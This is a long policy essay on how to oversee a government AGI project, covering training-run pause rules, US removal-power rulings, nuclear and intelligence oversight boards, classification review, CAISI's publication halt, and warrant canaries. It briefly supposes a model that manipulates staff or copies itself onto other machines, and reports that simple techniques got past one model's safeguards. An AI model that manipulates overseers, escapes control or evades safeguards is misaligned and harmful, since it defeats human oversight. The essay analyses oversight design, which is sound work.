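Under the proposal, an engineer who thought a training run had become dangerous would tell a designated senior colleague, who would halt it. Senior staff would take turns in this role and keep away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt in writing to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior executive official within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the problem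 at a lower level, the board would decide whether training could resume, again by a supermajority.

The president could also order an immediate halt, but Hastings-Woodhouse gives him no power to order a restart. The most important feature of her pause rules is that many people can stop the project, for many reasons, but only the board can restart it after a serious alarm.

One of her models is the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Workers pull it often, and most stops are short. Halting a large training run would leave a lot of expensive hardware idle, so an engineer who did it twice without good cause might not feel free to do it again. People with the legal right to halt a run would need protection when they use it.

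### When someone says there is no time

The NSA's surveillance programme survived the Justice Department's refusal in March 2004 because no law required the department's signature. When a board must approve each step, an official who claims an emergency must bring evidence that persuades a supermajority of its members. The official gains nothing by withholding the papers until the deadline has passed, because the project cannot proceed until the board approves it.

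For most training runs, the wait for board approval should be tolerable. A large run takes weeks or months to plan and carry out, and a board that receives information throughout could vote within days. Delay is harder to accept during an attack. Suppose foreign hackers were shutting down power stations and the project had a model that could find and fix the security flaws. Connecting it to outside networks would require the board's consent and a safety case that nobody had written. Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency procedures all concern stopping, and she proposes no fast route to approval. A president in that position would probably ignore the board, and much of the public would probably approve.

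Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must normally approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but the commissioner must review it within three working days, and a refusal ends it. Later review works for interception because officials can stop listening to a telephone, but it would work badly for an AI model that might copy itself onto other machines during those three days. An AGI statute could let two or three on-call board members approve narrow, reversible uses, and require a full board vote for anything irreversible, however urgent the request.

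### Nuclear boards that advised, and one that could refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on three American bodies, which differ mainly in whether their decisions were binding. The weakest was the Interim Committee of 1945. Its four scientific advisers were not full members, and she thinks the government appointed them partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. The advisers endorsed using the bomb on Japan. Other Manhattan Project scientists dissented in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, without effect.

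The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a firmer legal basis. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. She would choose an AGI board's members in much the same way. But the Energy Department can reject the safety board's recommendations, so she would give the AGI board binding powers modeled on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's five members set binding rules and make the final decisions in licensing disputes, while nearly 3,000 staff do most of the oversight of 54 nuclear power plants. An AGI board would have only one project to oversee and could make the main decisions itself.

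The best historical test of expert advice against a claim of urgency came in 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission had a statutory General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. All eight members who attended the October meeting advised against it. Six wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

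Three of the five commissioners also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but the law left the decision to President Truman. On 31 January 1950 he met the three advisers he had asked to study the question. According to the diary of one of them, David Lilienthal, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ended the meeting after about seven minutes. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after proceedings in which the charges included his opposition to the bomb.

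The committee had secret information, legal standing and the most distinguished members in the country, but it failed because its advice was not binding. Binding advice might not have made the country safer. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. A board with a veto can misjudge a rival, and a technical board is not especially well placed to judge one. This is a good reason for Hastings-Woodhouse to confine her board to technical safety, although she admits that fear of a rival would still influence how much risk its members accepted.

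### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect the members of such boards by giving them fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In Humphrey's Executor (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress then gave dozens of other agencies a similar structure.

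In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The decision overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president must be free to dismiss officers who exercise executive power. The FTC exercises that power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the government's name.

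Chief Justice Roberts based this on Article II's choice of a single president and on the debates of the first Congress in 1789. He also argued from accountability, quoting an earlier case: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." Voters can punish a president at the next election for a bad decision if he controls everyone who uses his power, but they do not know whom to blame if he shares it with officials he can't dismiss.

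The argument is weaker for a classified programme, because voters can't punish a decision they never hear about, such as the renewal of STELLARWIND before the 2004 election. Roberts could answer that secrecy makes an unelected board even less accountable, since the public wouldn't know about its decisions either. That seems right, but the board's job is to check the project before it does something irreversible, and an election can only come afterwards.

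Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and leaves the question to Congress and the president. She noted that the two had built independent agencies together for well over a century. She wrote that accountability to the president is one value among several, including stability and impartiality. She also pointed out that rules about party balance mean little if a president can dismiss every member from the other party. The FTC had only two commissioners left when she wrote.

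She lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest precedent for an AGI board, among the agencies now likely to lose their independence. President Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

An AGI board would probably be in a worse position than the FTC. The FTC mostly regulates private companies, while the board could block the president from proceeding with a programme in his own branch, possibly a military one. Roberts recalled that most early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and that the framers of the Constitution deliberately rejected this arrangement. A president's lawyers would argue the board was such a council.

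The decision has limits. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may merely assist the legislature. He also left open the position of judges on specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) raises another open question, whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom a department head appointed. The answer could matter for the board's staff.

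### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected one board, the Federal Reserve's, by letting Governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continues. The vote was five to four. President Trump had tried to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the justices held that courts can review a president's reasons for dismissing a governor, that a governor must first receive notice and a chance to respond, and that a judge can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. Roberts wrote that accepting the government's arguments would have turned protection from dismissal without cause "into at-will employment", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026).

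An AGI overseer would want all of these protections, especially the right to stay in office during the case. But the Court justified them by the Federal Reserve's history. It traced the central bank's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had accepted as free from political control. It is hard to think of a similar historical precedent for a board that licenses a secret weapons-related programme, and the War Department of 1789 answered to the president.

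### How the privacy board lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows what happens to a security overseer when its members lose their seats. Congress created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It can investigate, advise and publish reports, but it can't block anything.

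In January 2025 the board had three Democrats, one Republican and an empty seat. The White House asked the Democrats to resign and dismissed them when they did not. The remaining member could not lawfully vote to open an investigation or issue a report in the board's name. The board had also lost these powers between early 2017 and October 2018, without any dismissals, because members left and nobody replaced them in time.

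Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The statute did not mention dismissal, but Judge Reggie Walton concluded that Congress had meant to protect the members, because a board that has to criticise the executive needs independence from it. On 21 May 2025 he declared the dismissals void. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), he recognised LeBlanc's term as running to January 2028. Felten's term had already ended, but he could stay until January 2026 at the latest.

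In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling on 1 July, less than six weeks after it was issued. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that in October the court took the case off its calendar to wait for the decision in *Slaughter*. Felten's remaining time in office ran out while the case was on hold.

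After Slaughter, LeBlanc's one good remaining argument is that a board that only investigates and reports exercises no executive power. The government can answer that Congress placed the board inside the executive branch and told it to advise the president. Public reports do not make clear how the appeals court has handled the case since June. Whatever the court decides, LeBlanc's return alone would not have restored the quorum, and most of the time in which he might have done useful work has passed.

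### The Cyber Safety Review Board and the bills to replace it

Another oversight body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, disappeared in the same month with less resistance. President Biden had ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major hacking incidents, roughly as crash investigators examine air accidents. Its members came from government and private companies. In 2024 it published a report severely criticizing Microsoft for security failures that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

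On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. No statute had created the board, so its members had no term of office to defend in court.

Congress is now considering statutory replacements. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, members of both parties introduced a bill for a cyber and AI review board after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*). A statute would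 prevent a department from abolishing the board with a memo, but it would not settle who can dismiss the members. A board that reviews incidents also acts too late to stop a training run.

### Why Congress cannot simply keep the veto for itself

If the president can dismiss anyone who exercises executive power, Congress cannot protect the board's members by placing the board within the legislative branch. The Supreme Court ruled that out in Bowsher v. Synar (1986). A deficit-reduction law had given the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, the power to decide on spending cuts that the president then had to order. The president appoints the Comptroller General, but only Congress can remove him. The Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, and that deciding on the cuts was execution.

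In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let a single house of Congress cancel an executive decision. In 1991 it rejected a board of nine members of Congress who could veto the decisions of the authority that ran Washington's airports. A congressional committee that approved or refused each training run would almost certainly be struck down for the same reasons.

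An American oversight body therefore probably cannot have both the power to block the project and protection from dismissal by the president. Blocking the project is an exercise of executive power, so the president could probably dismiss the members of a body that can do it. The president cannot dismiss the members of a body that belongs to Congress, but that body can only investigate, report and persuade. An independent agency that investigates for Congress might keep some protection from dismissal, though the Court has not said how much.

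This comes from the American Constitution and is not inherent to approval boards. The British commissioners who approve warrants can refuse them, and the government normally can't remove a commissioner unless both houses of Parliament agree.

### Four ways round the problem

#### Judges as members

Federal judges hold office for life, but the president could presumably still remove a judge from an AGI board. Early American boards included the Chief Justice, and Sotomayor's dissent relied on them. Roberts replied that the president could have removed the Chief Justice from such a board, though not from the Supreme Court. Congress could instead send each request to a court, as it does with surveillance orders. But courts decide cases and issue warrants, and judging whether a model is safe enough to train looks more like licensing a reactor. Judges would also depend on the project to understand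 the technology.

#### Automatic succession

A statute could give every member a Senate-confirmed deputy who would take over as soon as the seat became empty. This would deal well with resignation, slow nominations and illness, as a similar rule did in Ashcroft's case. It would deal less well with dismissal, because the president can dismiss the deputy too. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, the deputy attorney general also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Succession means a president may have to dismiss more people, which makes the dismissals more visible. That visibility helped to bring Nixon down, but a secret programme might hide the dismissals.

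#### The quorum

A low quorum would have helped the privacy board, because an investigative watchdog must act to be useful. It would be a mistake for an approval board, because a president could dismiss the doubters and leave two loyal members to approve everything. If the quorum is high and the law forbids each step until the board consents, dismissing members stops the project.

How the law counts votes matters just as much. Suppose a board has five seats and needs four votes to approve a step. If the president dismisses two members, the other three can't approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement. If the law instead requires only two-thirds of the members present, two of those three can approve a step. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the tools Congress still has. It also notes that they can make an agency slow or unable to act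 at all, and an approval board has to accept that risk to get the protection.

These rules make dismissal less useful without limiting the president's power to dismiss anyone, so Slaughter does not forbid them. The president would still get his way if the Senate quickly confirmed compliant members, and he might claim that as commander-in-chief he could ignore the board in an emergency.

Congress should also plan for the possibility that the Supreme Court will strike down the members' protection against dismissal. When the Court finds such a protection invalid, it usually removes that clause and leaves the rest of the law in force. An AGI board would then keep its veto, but its members would lose their protection, and the president would control both the project and the check on it. The statute could provide that permission to train large models ends if the protection is struck down. Bowsher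 offers some precedent for respecting such a choice. The deficit law in that case contained a fallback procedure in case the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, and the Court let the fallback take effect.

#### Money that depends on a sitting board

Congress could bar the project from spending money on a large training run unless a board with a full quorum has approved the run. Although the president can dismiss the board's members, he cannot appropriate money, and officials who knowingly spend funds Congress has not provided commit a crime. In his concurrence in Slaughter, Justice Gorsuch named control of appropriations as the most notable tool Congress still has to influence how the president uses delegated power. He also warned that Congress can give away a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back, because the president can veto the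 attempt. Congress would therefore do best to write the condition into the first law that funds the project.

The spending condition would have to be tight. Defence budgets contain large, flexible accounts, some of them classified, and officials under pressure find ways to use them. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Pentagon paid soldiers with about $8 billion that Congress had provided for research. An AGI project could also avoid government accounts altogether, since private companies already own the data centres and might train the model at their own expense in return for later contracts. A spending rule would have to cover such arrangements, and someone outside the executive would need access to the accounts to check that officials obeyed it.

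## Cleared members with a right to publish

An oversight body that cannot block an AGI project may still be able to tell the public about it. In this design, the government clears a few outsiders, such as scientists and retired judges, to examine the project's secrets. They may publish their conclusions but not the secrets. Because they only investigate and report, they are more likely than an approval board's members to keep some protection from dismissal after *Slaughter*.

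A statute has to grant the right to publish, because people normally give it up when they receive a clearance. Those who handle the most sensitive secrets sign agreements to submit their writing for official review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, skipped the review for his book on the fall of Saigon. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from the book, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information.

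### From access to release

Members first need access to documents and interviews, and the statute has to specify who decides if the agency refuses a request. If the agency's own head decides, members see only what the agency chooses to show them. Congress can also narrow access, as it did in 2015 when it barred the privacy board described in the previous section from information about covert action.

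Drafting is the stage that members control most. They can reach their own conclusions, provided they have a quorum and a staff. They can also make the later stages easier by writing the public version first, so that the main findings do not depend on paragraphs that will be removed.

The draft then goes to classification review, where each agency marks the passages it considers secret. Under the ordinary rules, the agency that owns a secret makes the final decision about releasing it, even when the report criticises that agency. Members who object have to negotiate with the agency. An interagency panel hears some appeals, but it is also made up of executive officials, and the president can overrule it.

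An official responsible for publishing the report may be able to delay it until it no longer matters, even if they can't change its text.

An AGI statute could give agencies 30 days to identify each passage they want removed and explain the harm it would cause, then let the board publish anything they had not challenged. It could also separate facts from judgements, letting officials remove the size of a training run but not the board's statement that it does not believe the project can control its newest model. Officials would probably object that this statement reveals the existence of a new model. The statute would therefore need a short list of conclusions that nobody may classify, including whether the board got the access it asked for and whether it thinks the project is obeying the law.

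### The privacy board's reports

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published two reports in 2014 on surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had exposed the year before. In the January report, three of the board's five members concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had no adequate basis in the statute the government relied on. They found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. The other two members published dissents on the legal question. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

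The July report covered a programme for intercepting foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but criticised some less central parts. During the review, it persuaded the government to declassify more than 100 facts about how the programme worked.

Agencies made the final decisions about secrecy throughout, and the board got much of what it wanted by persuading them. But it was bargaining over programmes that Snowden had already made public. The board had less success with XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet traffic. Its report on the tool stayed classified, and in 2021 Travis LeBlanc, who voted against the report, could publish only a redacted statement of his reasons.

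By April 2026 the board had no quorum, and its staff wrote the report that came out that month. Staff can describe a programme, but the report could not include the board's findings or a dissent because no member had voted on it. An agency that dislikes such a report can say it represents only the employees who wrote it.

### A board whose orders stood unless the president stepped in

In 1992, Congress reversed the usual burden for records about the assassination of President Kennedy by presuming that every record should be public. An agency that wanted to withhold anything needed clear and convincing evidence of a specific harm that outweighed the public interest. The Assassination Records Review Board decided whether the evidence was good enough. Its five members were private citizens, whom the president chose after considering nominations from associations of historians, archivists and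 lawyers.

If the board ordered the release of an executive-branch record, the agency could appeal only to the president, who had 30 days to decide and could not delegate the decision. This discouraged obstruction, because an official had to ask the president to take personal responsibility for keeping a Kennedy document secret. The FBI appealed several early orders to President Clinton, then withdrew the appeals after negotiations. Clinton is not known to have overruled the board. By the time the board closed in 1998, it had voted on more than 27,000 records, and agencies had agreed to release about 33,000 others without a vote.

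The board's power over release did not guarantee that it would see every record. In January 1995 the Secret Service destroyed files on some of Kennedy's trips in the autumn of 1963, although the law forbade it. Records whose release the board had agreed to postpone were due out by October 2017 unless the president certified that releasing them would still do harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both granted extensions, and the board no longer existed to contest them. Many of the passages still withheld came out only in March 2025.

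These records were also about 30 years old when the board started work, and a president who lets an old informant's name be released may still withhold last month's test results. An AGI oversight body could still use the rule about who must act. Congress probably can't remove the president from the process. When President George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 law, he said that his authority to protect such information came from the Constitution and that no statute could limit it. But a statute can require the president to object personally, in writing and by a deadline.

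### Two British answers

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a single lawyer, usually a senior barrister, who works part-time with a high security clearance and a very small staff. The reviewer reports on how the terrorism laws operate, and the Home Secretary must lay the annual report promptly before Parliament. Officials see a draft to point out errors and secrets, but the reviewer decides the conclusions. When David Anderson reviewed the intelligence agencies' bulk surveillance powers in 2016, he drew on about 60 secret case studies and published descriptions of many of them in a form the agencies could accept.

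A reviewer who works alone does not need a quorum, and a minister who edited the report would have to explain the changes to a well-known barrister with press contacts. But the Home Secretary appoints the reviewer and decides whether to renew the appointment. Another weakness is that one part-time lawyer would find an AGI project's safety cases much harder to review than its legal powers.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members of Parliament, drawn from both houses. Before it publishes a report, it must send the text to the prime minister, who can require the committee to remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. If anything is removed, the committee must say so in the report, and it marks each gap with asterisks so readers can see where text is missing.

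The statute sets no deadline for the prime minister to clear a report, and in 2019 that mattered more than the redactions. The committee had finished a report on Russian interference in British politics, agreed the redactions with the agencies, and sent the text to Boris Johnson on 17 October. Dominic Grieve, the chairman, said that prime ministers normally replied within ten working days, but Johnson had not cleared the report when Parliament dissolved in early November. He cleared it the day after he won the December election. By then the committee no longer existed, and Parliament did not form a new one until July 2020. The report came out on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it. One of its main criticisms was that the government had not sought evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Publishing that during the campaign might have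 embarrassed ministers, but it probably would not have helped Russia.

### The Senate can publish over the president's objection

The US Senate gave itself a stronger power when it created its intelligence committee in 1976. Under section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the committee may vote to disclose classified information if it decides that doing so serves the public interest. It then notifies the president and waits five days. If the president objects personally and in writing, and certifies that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public's interest in knowing, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate. The Senate debates in closed session and then votes. If it votes to disclose, the procedure gives the president no further appeal.

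The Senate appears never to have used section 8 to overrule a president. Its best opportunity was the committee's study of the CIA's torture of detainees after 2001. In April 2014 the committee voted to publish a summary of about 500 pages, but it sent the text to the executive for declassification instead of starting the section 8 procedure. The CIA's first redactions covered about 15% of the text, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said they removed key facts. Months of bargaining reduced that share to about 7%. The summary came out in December, weeks before her party lost control of the Senate.

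A cruder route to publication is the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which bars anyone from questioning members of Congress outside Congress about what they say in either house. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a late-night subcommittee meeting to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest in the record. The Supreme Court held in Gravel v. United States (1972) that the clause protected him and the aide who helped him prepare. The clause did not protect his arrangement with a private publisher. In Doe v. McMillan (1973) the Court extended the immunity to a committee's staff and consultants for their work on a report, but not to officials who distributed it to the public.

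Congress could use this for an AGI project by hiring cleared scientists as consultants to a committee. The executive couldn't prosecute them for helping to write the committee's report. Senators have access to secrets through their office, so they have no clearance for a president to revoke. But the Senate can still punish a member who ignores its rules, and the executive chooses what to tell the committee. A section 8 vote needs a majority of senators willing to take the blame if the disclosure does harm, and presidents usually have enough allies in the Senate to prevent such a majority.

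### How the government's AI testers stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office that tests advanced models at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had no such protection. No statute gave it a right to publish, but it published regularly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* assessed a Chinese model released in November 2025. In May 2026 CAISI reported on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST found that it did worse on some tests that its developer had not reported.

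The centre concluded that Chinese developers were falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that the centre probably had a political agenda. Outsiders could debate the conclusion because the results were public.

By then the centre was losing influence within the government. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

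About a week after Trump signed the June executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried the order out. The centre could still test models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reported security reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman it quoted spoke only of a "whole-of-government effort". Officials therefore made no public security claim that anyone could examine, and without the leak, people might have learned of the pause only by noticing,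 after some months, that the reports had stopped.

The first prominent objection came from the president's own party. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In the letter, which his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued mainly from competition with China, pointing out that the centre had published security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that American businesses could avoid them. He could only make a request, because no law entitled the centre to publish.

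Some publication resumed within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is a full technical report on a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, followed on 23 July. In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

The GLM-5.2 report makes the stated reason for the halt harder to accept as a general rule. It compares GLM-5.2 with American models on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The centre had therefore published a measure of the hacking ability of the same model that reportedly worried officials in June. Officials have not explained why. Perhaps they decided that a single score did no harm, or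 that the comparison made American companies look good.

Around the end of September the administration renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match the president's preferred term for AI. NIST also retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

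On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

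The same story says that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad, given the three assessments of Chinese models. On 24 November the centre also asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. But no separate public assessment of a leading American model appears to have come out since the halt. The centre's predecessor published two in late 2024, jointly with the British institute. Readers now can't tell whether silence about American models means that they passed, that they failed, or that nobody asked for permission to publish.

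The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the administration's secret testing framework. It received 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September settlement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

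### Why should anyone believe the overseer?

A cleared board might be free to publish anything about an AGI project except the secrets. If it announced that all was well, the public would still have little reason to believe it, according to the political theorist Rahul Sagar's argument in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Citizens can't judge secret policies themselves, so they rely on someone with access. That person has to keep most of the secrets, because disclosing them would do damage and the executive would stop sharing information. The public therefore hears a conclusion without the evidence, and can't distinguish an overseer who looked hard and found nothing wrong from one who was lazy, deceived or captured. An overseer who raises the alarm has a similar problem, because the executive can call the alarm partisan and nobody outside can check.

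In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of telephone records because he sat on the intelligence committee, but he could not disclose it. He warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He was right, but the warning had little effect until Edward Snowden leaked the documents two years later.

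Sagar concludes that leaks to the press are an unavoidable check, though a poor one, since the public can't easily judge an anonymous leaker's motives. He would excuse officials who disclose wrongdoing if they have clear evidence, reveal no more than they need to, avoid disproportionate harm and identify themselves.

One reply is that citizens can judge an overseer by its record. In 2014 the same five members of the privacy board wrote two reports within six months, and a majority of them called one programme unlawful and endorsed most of the other. A board that was captured, or that opposed all surveillance, would be unlikely to reach both conclusions. Published dissents help too, because members with different politics have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. Sagar could answer that readers could assess those reports only because Snowden had already published so much.

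Delayed disclosure is another possible check. A board that knows its full report will become public in ten years has a reason to write one it can defend. The board could also publish a digital fingerprint of the classified report on the day it finishes writing. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would let anyone confirm, when the report came out, that nobody had rewritten it. Ten years may be far too late for an AGI project, but the prospect of exposure could still affect how members behave now.

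Other writers set a lower standard for the overseer. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher, argued in 1999 that a democracy can keep a policy secret if citizens can openly debate whether to keep secrets of that kind. The legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets, which people know they are not being told, from deep secrets, whose existence they don't suspect. A board that can say only "there is a programme here, and we disagree with its leaders about whether it is safe" has turned a deep secret into a shallow one. Congress can then hold a closed hearing, and other scientists can ask questions. People with more power than the board now know that they should look into the programme, though Sagar's problem remains because nobody can verify the board's judgement.

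### What a published finding gives away

The government can point to real harms from publication. A finding about a dangerous capability can help people who want to misuse it. Rivals can learn from a high score how far ahead the project is, and thieves can learn which model is worth stealing. A detailed description of a test helps developers train a model to pass it.

The harm a published finding does depends largely on who can already use the model. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Criminals could have learned as much by trying the model, so the warnings mainly helped defenders. The House Committee on Homeland Security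 (2026), together with the House's committee on China, used CAISI's finding in a public report in November and put its own secret material in a classified annex.

Rivals can't test a model inside a closed AGI project, so they learn something new from a published score, while outside defenders can't use the score to choose safer software. The best reason to publish anything about such a model is accountability, which usually does not require the score. A board can say that a model exceeded the project's own safety limit and that the project's leaders used it anyway, without saying what the limit measured.

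Jake Taylor, who helped to establish the centre, wants more than this. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that powerful systems need consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. But developers can train on fully public tests. The GLM-5.2 report shows a workable compromise. It explains what several private tests measure and gives the scores, but does not release the tasks.

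A board might also want to publish a finding while withholding nearly all of the evidence. Suppose the project's model discovered a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The board could announce that the weakness exists and advise organisations to move to unaffected standards, without naming the broken algorithm or describing the method.

Other organisations could act on that. A bank, for example, could start replacing its encryption sooner without knowing how the attack works. But hostile intelligence services would also learn from the announcement that there is something to find and that AI can find it, which would make searching for it much more attractive. A vague announcement could also do harm if people panicked while guessing at what was broken.

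The board would also face Sagar's problem, since readers would have to take its word for all of it. It could reduce this problem by asking a second cleared body, with its own experts and no stake in the project, to confirm the finding before publication.

Under the ordinary rules, though, an agency could classify the whole discovery, and a board that wanted to warn the banks would first need the agency's permission.

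### A statement that stops

A board could avoid asking for permission by publishing a harmless statement on a schedule and stopping when it is no longer true. Internet companies have tried this and call the statement a "warrant canary". In November 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under the section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect telephone records. The sentence was missing from later reports. Journalists could not establish whether Apple had received such an order or had changed its wording because the government had issued new reporting rules. A canary works badly if readers don't know exactly what its absence means.

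A statute could set the wording and due dates of a form for members of an AGI board to sign every 60 days. By signing, a member would state that the project had given them everything they asked for and that nobody had restricted their clearance or blocked a report. An office outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, would post the forms it had received by noon on the due date. A member who could not truthfully sign would leave the form blank and say nothing more.

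This would work well against the most common attacks. Forms would be missing if officials refused access or if the president dismissed three members, so the dismissals would trigger the signal instead of preventing it. The arrangement would also have exposed the June instruction to CAISI on the next due date, without a leak. Because an adversary would learn only that the board and the project were in dispute, an emergency claim that might justify delaying a full report would be a weak reason to delay the form.

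The executive could argue that a blank form discloses a classified fact, so the statute should say that it does not. A president could also order members to sign. Courts have not settled whether the government can force a private company to keep publishing a false canary, and officials have less freedom to refuse than companies do. But a member who resigned instead of signing would leave a blank. The more serious danger is a loyal replacement who signs anything. The forms should therefore give each signer's name and appointment date, so that readers can see when all five were appointed in the last month.

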